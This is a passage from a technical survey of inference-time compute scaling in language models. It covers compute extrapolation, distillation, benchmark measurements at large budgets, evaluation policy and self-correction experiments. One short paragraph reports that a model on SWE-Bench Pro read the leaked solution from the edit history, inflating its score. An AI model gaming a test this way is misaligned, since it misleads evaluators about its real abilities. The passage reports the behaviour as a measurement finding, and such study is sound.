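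The pace of progress gives a rough idea of how much this training has helped. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed to a combined index of benchmark scores on which OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Many people credit the second change to AI agents that help write code for AI development. nostalgebraist asks whether it was instead the same effect of reinforcement learning that OpenAI had seen earlier. The timing fits both explanations, and a faster rise in scores does not show whether the models gained new abilities or became more reliable.

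### Reasoning past the training budget

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can respond to more inference compute. In the first, performance improves only up to the largest amount of compute the model used per task in training. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps rising beyond that amount. For example, a model trained on chains of up to 32,768 tokens would show compute extrapolation if writing a million tokens improved its performance further. The distinction applies to any method a model learns in training, such as writing a longer chain of thought or dividing work among more agents.

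The largest amount of compute used on any training task is a poor reference point, because a single unusual task could set it. Tillman therefore uses *N*, the amount per task such that 99 per cent of training compute went to tasks that used *N* or less. Suppose a developer spends 10¹⁷ operations on each of ten million tasks and 10²¹ on one more. The extra task uses only 0.1 per cent of the total, so *N* remains 10¹⁷. The model can hardly have learned to use 10²¹ operations well from a single task, so an improvement at that level would count as extrapolation.

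Two numbers describe how well a method extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond *N* with those below it. To find it, a researcher fits a curve *f* to performance at budgets up to *N* and extends it. At a larger budget *C*, the slope is the number *p* for which

actual performance = *f*(*N*) + *p* × [*f*(*C*) − *f*(*N*)]

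If a model scores 60 per cent at *N* and 70 per cent at ten times *N*, where the curve predicts 80, the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 means the earlier trend continues unchanged, and a slope of 0 means the extra compute does not improve the score.

By this measure, the game program MuZero had a ceiling of at least 100 in Go but only about 2 in the Atari games.

For language models, Tillman sees fairly good evidence that o1 and R1 could not extrapolate. R1-Zero's training record is consistent with this. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the length limit on attempts, and both accuracy and length jumped. This suggests that the old limit had been restricting the model, and that it learned to use longer chains once training allowed them. A direct test would instead give a finished model a much higher limit than it had in training.

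Tillman believes that AI companies began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects high ceilings where partial progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics and hacking, because a model can then tell which lines of work to continue. He thinks that in many cases the ceiling may be between a thousand and a million times *N*, or there may be no ceiling. Outsiders can rarely check these estimates because companies do not publish how much compute they used per task in training.

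If Tillman is right, inference compute can replace more training than the early reasoning models suggested, because a developer no longer has to train a model on tasks as long as the ones it will eventually do. Dangerous abilities would also be harder to test for, because a tester who spends $100 on a task might miss what the same model could do for someone who spends $100,000.

### Turning long reasoning into training data

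A model usually answers better after reasoning at length than when it answers immediately. A developer can therefore train a new model on the answers produced by long reasoning, then repeat the process with the new model. This is sometimes called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means giving a model more inference compute, and distillation means training another model to reproduce the results. Expert iteration, a closely related method, trains a network (the "apprentice") to imitate the results of combining the network with search (the "expert").

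The philosopher Toby Ord explains the idea in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), using AlphaGo Zero, which trained its network to copy the results of its own searches. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games per round and stopped improving when its network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting those results. Ord adds that Thomas Anthony and colleagues, and separately Paul Christiano, also arrived at the idea in 2017.

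In Ord's version for language models, a developer starts with an ordinary model such as GPT-4o and amplifies it with a long chain of thought. The next model learns to give the resulting answers without writing the chain. It then outperforms the first model at the same inference compute and can be amplified in turn. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute, so a 100-fold increase in inference compute is worth about a 25-fold increase in pre-training compute. If distillation preserved all of this gain, each such round would be worth a 25-fold increase in pre-training compute.

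Nobody knows whether distillation would preserve that much. Ord says the process could fail because it levels off quickly, needs a much larger network in each round, takes too long per round, or requires years of engineering. The theorems on chains of thought also suggest that, if the conjecture behind them is true, no amount of distillation could replace the chain on some tasks. Go may have been unusually well suited to distillation, because a strong player can often see a good move without calculating.

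Ord also describes less ambitious uses. A developer could have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, keep those that pass a check, and add them to the pre-training data of the next model. For essays, where no such check exists, the model could write many drafts, edit them several times and keep the best. It could also grade existing human texts so that the developer can discard the worst.

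Some of this is already common. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the creators of the FineWeb-Edu data set had the open model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate web pages for educational value, then used the ratings to train a smaller program that filtered the rest. The paper's goal for the field is a fully automatic loop in which a model produces, selects and learns from its own data, but it notes that most research still focuses on individual stages.

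DeepSeek's account of R1 gives the clearest public example of using a model's long reasoning as training data. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions, kept readable attempts with correct answers, and had people and an older model rewrite them more naturally. It fine-tuned the base model on the results and trained it again with reinforcement learning. The new model then produced many candidate answers, and DeepSeek used the best in another round of fine-tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this round used about 800,000 examples, including some that did not involve reasoning. A final stage of reinforcement learning produced R1.

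| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1444 |
| Base model fine-tuned on rewritten R1-Zero answers | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1534 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1687 |
| After fine-tuning on its own best answers and other data | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1746 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2029 |

In the second row, distillation on a few thousand examples recovered about 70 per cent of R1-Zero's gain on AIME, where the base model had scored 15.6 per cent. Smaller models can benefit too. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Unlike reinforcement learning in their tests, distillation clearly added ability, because the student learned from a stronger model.

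But R1's later stages did not produce a steady climb like AlphaGo Zero's. R1 was hardly better than R1-Zero on AIME and clearly worse on the Chinese olympiad. Its programming rating rose a lot, but this could be due to the additional code data or further training. DeepSeek mainly wanted to make the model readable and useful for ordinary tasks, so R1 is not a good test of how far repetition could go. R1 also differs from Ord's proposal because it learned to write better long chains rather than to do without them, so it still needed the inference compute.

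Little is public about how other companies use the loop. Ord mentions suggestions, unconfirmed by OpenAI, that the company trained its o3 model on many runs of o1. He points out that a company could repeat the process internally for some time before releasing anything, so outsiders might not know how capable its best model was.

### What the reward adds to human text

A model trained with verifiable rewards learns from its own attempts and from a verdict on each one. The human text it was pre-trained on did not contain those verdicts. The gains of R1-Zero, o1 and later models trained this way are therefore not evidence of what a model can achieve by thinking longer about human data alone.

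Reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong verdicts gives a model little new information. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 0.7 megabytes of information about correctness, while pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens of text. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the model can already do, since so few bits cannot teach it many new facts.

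But a model can gain a lot of new ability from a small amount of information. AlphaGo Zero received about as many bits from the results of its first 4.9 million games, over which it went from random play to far beyond the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. However, it could also copy the better moves that its searches found, whereas R1-Zero could learn only from its own chains of thought. So we can't tell from the number of bits how far reinforcement learning can take a language model.

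The verdicts also depend partly on people. In mathematics, DeepSeek took its questions from exams and competitions and compared the model's answers with reference answers. If a reference answer was wrong, training rewarded the model for repeating the mistake. In programming, DeepSeek judged the model's code by running it, so a solution no person had thought of could still earn the reward. Code and formal proofs are therefore better suited than exam questions to taking a model beyond what people already know.

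DeepSeek predicts that machines trained in this way will surpass people at any task a verifier can evaluate, however complex it is for humans. But with GRPO, a verifier is not enough, because the model must sometimes succeed in order to learn. If every attempt at an unsolved mathematical problem fails, even a perfect proof checker gives no useful signal, unless the developer can find easier problems that lead up to it.

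A base model that has had no such rewards would allow a cleaner test of whether longer reasoning alone can take a model beyond its human sources. Among a base model's 2,048 attempts at the hardest AIME problems, Yue and colleagues found correct solutions that were long and included self-checking. But a recent base model may not have learned only from people. DeepSeek found that some web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of their abilities before its own reinforcement learning began.

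## Measurements of released models at different inference budgets

Anyone who can pay for a released model can measure how its score changes with the inference budget. This is especially useful to evaluators, because a test that stops a model too early can miss some of its abilities. These measurements cover longer and harder tasks than the experiments described so far. But developers disclose little about how they trained their models, so it is harder to work out how much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace.

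### Budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has compared models over an unusually wide range of inference budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. They added earlier AISI results on two sets of hacking tasks, bringing the total to 12 models.

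Each model worked on a task in one long run. Whenever the text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. On the five main sets, each model made five runs per task with feedback and five without. After each submission, the model received either a correct-or-incorrect result or a score in the runs with feedback, and only confirmation that the program had saved its answer in the others.

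In both conditions, a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, so scores could not fall as the budget grew. Even without feedback, a user could match these scores only by having some way to pick out the right answer afterwards. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores were lower on most of the task sets. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

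The table shows how much scores rose as the budget increased past the point where published tests usually stop. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: 12 advanced mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
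| Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench: 86 command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench: 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. More tokens seem to offer little further gain there only because the budget rose by little more than a third. On 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI also ran five models with up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Three were still improving at that limit. The other two had levelled off, the oldest model at a low score and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at a high one.

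On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models may have lacked medical knowledge that reasoning could not supply, as DeepSeek's smaller V4 model lacked facts. Or the language model that graded the answers may have missed further improvements, or the set-up may not have suited the task. McFadyen and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct.

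The FrontierMath result is based on very few problems. Each problem counts for 8.3 points, so the average gain was 1.4 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The newer models may also have seen some of the problems in training.

### Feedback and fresh attempts

Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Submissions after the first added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three sets, feedback did not significantly change models' success rates.

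A model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try the next most plausible one. Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may therefore come from elimination rather than better reasoning. The result with feedback is most relevant to tasks where the model would find out anyway whether an attempt failed, such as hacking.

The researchers also estimated the effect of splitting the budget of one long run across ten short runs. The share of tasks solved in at least one run rose from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved fewer FrontierMath problems in ten short runs than in one long run. This suggests that newer models make better use of a long run, though the evidence is weak because it comes from 12 problems.

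### Newer models and longer tasks

McFadyen and colleagues separated the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs. Newer models had greater reach on all six task sets in this analysis, were more reliable on five, and were more efficient on four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most later ones kept improving at larger budgets. A test with a small budget therefore tends to underestimate the newest models most.

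In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. The minimum number of tokens rose roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. As a result, the longest tasks are the first to become unsolvable under a fixed budget. No model completed The Last Ones, which takes people about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

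AISI also gives a rule of thumb: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. By this rule, an hour-long task needs about 1,000 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the fitted exponent implies at most 60 times as many. The exponent is the better guide because it comes from the data.

The budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which here means how long a person would take to do a task that the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. For the best models on the hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher budget. The models must also have failed long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens, because otherwise 20 times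 the budget should have lengthened the horizon at least 20-fold, not sevenfold.

### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

Scores often rise in roughly a straight line when the horizontal axis shows compute on a logarithmic scale. Such a line has the form

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

which is the same as

compute = 10^((score − *a*)/*b*)

The compute needed therefore grows exponentially with the score. At 12 points per tenfold increase, going from 50 to 86 per cent takes 1,000 times as much compute.

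Toby Ord pointed out in a January 2025 piece for Forethought that needing exponentially more compute is typical of brute force, such as trying the same approach over and over. OpenAI's charts for o1 looked much like Brown and colleagues' charts for repeated sampling. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but the charts gave little evidence either way. He suggested that a steeper line or a higher plateau would be a better sign of progress. The newer models in the AISI tests show a higher plateau on FrontierMath.

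Ord also noted that OpenAI's o3 had spent about $3,000 on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. He expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, which would close the gap in five years. Costs have probably fallen faster. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, though the estimate depends heavily on which scores it includes. At that rate, the gap would close in under 20 months.

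A straight line can also arise without brute force. Suppose a test has four tasks that take a person 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes, and an agent needs 10,000 tokens for each minute of human work. Each tenfold increase in the budget then adds one solved task, so the score rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. People paid by the hour would produce the same line if their scores were plotted against their wages. The budget has to grow exponentially because the tasks were chosen with exponentially increasing lengths, not because the agent is inefficient.

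Greenblatt (February 2026) made a similar argument in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He proposed measuring an agent's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. An agent that spends $10 on $100 worth of work and $100 on $1,000 worth is equally economical on both. Only a rising share is a warning sign, because people would soon become cheaper than the agent if it continued. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost, but he illustrated the argument with invented data.

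Ord replied with data from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. At low budgets, the length of task that models could complete grew faster than the amount spent. But newer models sometimes cost more per hour of human work than older ones, both at their most economical point and at the point where they stopped improving. Greenblatt answered that METR had obtained this data by cutting long runs short, so it did not show what an agent could achieve if it planned for a small budget. Ord accepted this.

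AISI's later finding supports Greenblatt for the tasks it covers. With an exponent of 1 or less, the successful run with the fewest tokens uses no more tokens per hour of human work on long tasks than on short ones. But the data include only tasks that some agent solved, so they cannot show how many tokens the unsolved ones would take.

### Exchange rates across released models

Measuring how far inference can replace training requires comparing models with different amounts of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla combined public benchmark scores with estimates of the models' training compute, grouped the models by training compute and by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. On these averages, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained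 with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300.

Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

The exchange rate in compute is probably lower still, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the tenfold cut in training compute came equally from parameters and training tokens, each token would take about 3.2 times less compute, and the rate would be about 4.5. If the models were the same size and differed only in training data, the rate would remain 14. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated a rate of 10 to 100 for most language tasks.

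This comparison is uncontrolled. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so the gap between two groups labelled 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ could be from 3-fold to 30-fold. The models also come from different developers and periods, with different data and training methods. Those that write the most tokens usually do so because their developers trained them to reason at length, so their higher scores reflect that training as well as the extra tokens. A controlled experiment would train a series of models in the same way with different amounts of compute and run each at several inference budgets, as Jones did in Hex.

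OpenAI's two gpt-oss models come closer, because the company released them together and used about nine times as much training compute for the larger one. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, the larger model scored higher at every token budget. Its lead grew with extra tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase. Its lead shrank on tau2-bench, which tests tool use, because the smaller model gained more.

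Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, had more control over the problems. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. The problems included adding lists of numbers and checking whether brackets matched, and the researchers made them harder by making them longer. For a problem of length *n*, the chance of success fell roughly as

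*e*^(−*n*/*ν*)

towards a floor, where a larger *ν* means that the model can handle longer problems. In addition, *ν* rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied it by about 1.6.

Laber and colleagues counted tokens only in correct answers to problems of the same length, and found that larger models did not write systematically shorter answers. This is compatible with Ruiloba Portilla's finding that models with more training compute need fewer tokens to reach a given score, because a larger model can score higher with the same number of tokens by getting more answers right.

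Their fitted curves for addition can be used to estimate how many attempts the smallest model would need to match one attempt by the largest. The estimates below assume independent attempts of equal length, a perfect verifier, and success rates that start at 100 per cent and fall towards zero.

| Numbers to add | Smallest model succeeds | Largest model succeeds | Attempts needed to match | Compute relative to one large-model answer |
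|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 | 0.3 times |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 62 | 1.3 times |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | About 1,700 | 36 times |
| 300 | 0.001% | 44% | About 50,000 | About 1,100 times |

On short lists, the small model with many attempts uses less compute than the large model. Beyond about 100 numbers, the compute it needs to match the large model rises exponentially. So even for a single type of problem, the amount of inference compute needed to replace training compute can depend strongly on difficulty. These are small models on artificial tasks, and a longer chain of thought might do better than independent attempts.

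### When more effort loses tasks

Many released models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied this setting for eight models on four benchmarks. The models usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On 89 command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at the next setting up, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort.

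Each model attempted each command-line task only once per setting, so chance could explain this. If both settings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues therefore do not treat such reversals as proof that higher effort does harm. In data with four runs per setting, higher effort still failed some tasks that lower effort solved, about as often as expected by chance. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found similar noise when it repeated ten tasks that only one of two effort settings had solved. This time, both settings solved six of them.

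The evidence on cost is clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Agents checked their work more at higher effort settings, including on tasks they would have solved anyway.

Effort also changed how agents found their answers. The standard version of SWE-Bench Pro leaves the correct solution in the software's edit history. GPT-5.6-sol read the solution on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at the highest setting, and its score rose from 61.4 to 77.3 per cent. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1 per cent at both settings, so its apparent gain from extra reasoning probably came from copying. Some other models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, still improved with effort in the corrected version. Its score rose from 54.5 to 72.7 per cent.

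Starting at low effort and retrying at the highest setting only after a failed check did at least as well as always using the highest setting. On the command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent and cut its cost by 17 per cent. Part of the advantage comes from having two attempts, and the method needs a reliable check.

### Agents and people over longer periods

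METR (2026) notes that a score at one fixed budget becomes less useful when agents keep improving at high spending. It also observes that on most tasks today, agents' scores flatten sooner than people's as spending rises.

In a two-week AtCoder programming contest in 2022, contestants wrote programs to draw rectangles on a grid for the highest possible score, and nobody knew the best solution. Two agents from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each made five 24-hour attempts at the same task, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. They improved quickly in the first few hours and had levelled off by the end of the day. The top human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days and finished well ahead.

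Repeated sampling provides a baseline for these curves. If two agents make *k* and *m* independent attempts and each keeps its best, the first wins with probability *k*/(*k* + *m*). This is the rule in Jones's toy game, and it adds 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in attempts. By the end of the day, the agents were gaining more slowly than this baseline, while the people were gaining faster than it over the longer period. The people seem to have been learning from their earlier attempts as well as making more of them.

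This was a single task, and the agents had one day while the contestants had two weeks. The human group also included only the contestants who ranked highest at the end, which favours people who improved late.

Agents have done better in live contests. Sakana AI reports that its agent won an AtCoder contest against 804 people, using about $1,300 of compute. In July 2026, OpenAI's system beat 12 of the world's best programmers in AtCoder's final, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. One leading competitor guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score on the optimization problem. Agents can therefore outperform people given the same amount of time, even if people would eventually catch up.

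### Capability evaluations

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown of OpenAI proposes replacing single benchmark scores with curves of performance against compute. He is particularly concerned about tests for dangerous abilities. In his Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), he notes that these tests typically spend less than $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million, at least 100,000 times as much. If performance is still rising when a test stops, the result gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

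McFadyen and colleagues recommend similar curves. They add that evaluators should compare models over the same range of budgets and report the rules on feedback and resubmission. These rules should match the use the test is meant to represent. Counting a task as solved if any submission is correct suits a test of hacking, where the attacker can see what works. The same rule would overstate a model's usefulness for medical advice, where patients cannot easily tell which of several answers is right.

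Evaluators cannot run every test at the largest budget an attacker might afford. Brown points out that the only sure way to know what an agent will do after a month is to run it for a month. AISI is developing methods to predict high-budget results from runs at lower budgets. Such predictions are risky because performance can level off just beyond the tested range, and newer models may keep improving beyond their training budgets.

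### Rules based on training compute

Some proposed AI regulations would limit how much compute a developer may use for training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with monitoring above 10²². Such limits work less well if a model below the threshold can match one above it by using more inference compute.

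Ord worried that inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 10²⁷. At 14 times as many tokens for each tenfold increase in training compute, that would take nearly 3,000 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training thresholds remain useful, because scores levelled off in every period studied and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. But the analysis did not cover repeated sampling, and Epoch AI's 2023 estimates suggest that sampling can replace far more training when answers are easy to check. Thresholds may therefore be least effective for abilities such as hacking, where attackers can test their own attempts.

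Ruiloba Portilla sees a greater challenge in the distillation loop that Ord describes. A rule that counts only the final training run would miss the inference compute used to produce the training data, and the loop gets cheaper as inference costs fall. If the same money buys more inference each year, regulators may have to lower the limit on training compute to keep restricting the same abilities.

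## Experiments on whether longer reasoning repairs errors and contradictions

A higher score at a larger inference budget doesn't show which errors the extra reasoning removed. A model trained on human text can inherit at least five kinds of defect. Majority voting, longer reasoning and checks against something outside the model should affect each of them differently:

| Defect | Majority vote | Longer reasoning | Outside check |
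|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Removes most of them | Can catch them, but can add new ones | Catches those it covers |
| Contradictions between authors | Picks the more common claim | Can find the conflict, but may lack the evidence to settle it | Can settle it |
| Errors most authors share | Reinforces them | Helps if the error conflicts with something else the model has learned | Can expose them |
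| Facts stored but not connected | Does little if the model never makes the connection | Can write the facts down and combine them | Can confirm a guess |
| Facts never recorded | Does nothing | Helps only if other facts imply them | Can supply them |

These entries follow from the theory. Experiments have tested many of them, usually by asking the same question and varying how long a model reasons or whether it reviews its answer.

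### Random mistakes

The most direct test of whether a model can catch its own errors is to have it review its answer without any feedback. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks this way. They also found that this review can turn right answers into wrong ones, according to *AhaPro* (2026).

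Whether a review helps depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *s*

If a review fixes 20 per cent of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10 per cent of its right ones, a model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy rises to 55 per cent, but one that starts at 90 per cent falls to 83 per cent. The more accurate the model is to begin with, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil if the review is to raise its accuracy.

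Huang and colleagues published their result about a year before the first reasoning models appeared. Reinforcement learning has since taught models such as R1-Zero to reconsider their steps. *AhaPro* also mentions SCoRe, which trains self-correction directly, using reinforcement learning over several rounds of answers. These models can correct themselves without feedback when they answer, but they learned to do so from outside feedback during training.

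Whether self-correction helps also depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* argues that researchers should ask where it works, since a model can check some answers against explicit constraints. *AhaPro* cites evidence that models correct their reasoning better when someone tells them where the error is, which suggests that finding a mistake is often harder than fixing it.

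Longer reasoning can also create mistakes. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built simple tasks to test this. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. To compare different lengths of reasoning, they asked models to use larger or smaller reasoning budgets and, separately, drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

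Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 was right 70 per cent of the time in its shortest answers and 30 per cent in its longest. The models' reasoning often included the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and ended in a wrong answer. But when the distractors were pieces of Python code, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with larger reasoning budgets.

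Ranking answers by length shows only a correlation between length and accuracy. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so its long answers could be worse even if the extra reasoning did no harm. Requesting a larger reasoning budget is a better test of cause, and R1's steep decline did not appear in that test. On a set of logic puzzles, most models' longer answers were less accurate, yet several models solved more puzzles when asked to reason more. Opus 4's decline on the fruit question is stronger evidence that extra reasoning does harm, because it appeared both when answers were ranked by length and when a larger budget was requested.

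In another task, models had to predict grades. With longer reasoning, some abandoned a sensible first guess in favour of factors that sounded relevant but weren't. Providing outside evidence, in the form of a few worked examples in the prompt, largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make reasoning fail, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested for the effect on existing benchmarks, again by ranking five answers by length. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. With misleading material added to the prompt, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every benchmark. Longer reasoning therefore seems riskier when the prompt contains irrelevant or misleading text, although this evidence too is only a correlation.

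### Contradictions

A model can contradict itself even when its training data contain no contradictions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, all of which followed the same street map. A model trained on the shortest routes almost always predicted a legal next turn, and 97 per cent of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

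They then tested whether the model's predictions implied a single map. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes are legal after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.10 for treating such pairs alike. The researchers also forced detours, giving each turn the model chose a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by the legal turn it rated least likely. Only 6 per cent of the resulting routes were valid.

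A larger model trained on random walks scored 0.50 on the same scale. About half its routes remained valid even when the researchers replaced three-quarters of the turns. But the map they drew from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions, and they concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. From that activity they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections, and they could recover most of the street connections. The model represented the street map well but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position, mainly late in long rides when the destination was still far away, which rarely happened in training. When they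 strengthened the internal signal for the correct position, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

So a model can behave inconsistently because it fails to use what it has learned. A chain of thought might repair this failure, for instance by recording the current position after every turn, but the taxi model could write only turns. In the models trained on shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections, which suggests that these models never learned a map that a chain of thought could use.

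The training data caused the difference, and purposeful human behaviour may be poor data for learning a world model. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on championship games did much worse on their tests than one trained on artificially generated games. Good players reach only a small share of the positions the rules allow, just as taxi drivers taking the shortest route use only a small share of the possible routes.

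General language models have similar inconsistencies. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further statements could be true. It scored only 0.21 on a measure of how consistently it treated such pairs.

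Consistency checks test for contradictions of this kind where nobody knows the right answer. In chess, for example, exchanging the colours and turning the board round should not change how good a position is for the player to move. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues applied such checks to game-playing programs and to GPT-4's forecasts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed ten checks for forecasts, one of which requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to 1. They counted a pair of forecasts as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a probability of 50 per cent and its opposite 60 per cent.

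OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this check on 58 per cent of questions from forecasting websites and 52 per cent of questions based on news articles. When the researchers reworded a question, the model also gave a clearly different probability more than half the time. It answered each question separately, so it could not check its answers against each other for contradictions, however long it reasoned about each one.

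Paleka and colleagues therefore tried using inference compute to make forecasts more consistent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, writes a related one such as its negation, and gets the model's forecast for both. It treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market and finds the consistent forecasts that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against them. If the model gives 50 per cent to an event and 70 per cent to its opposite, the program changes these to about 40 and 60. It can then repeat the process on the revised forecasts.

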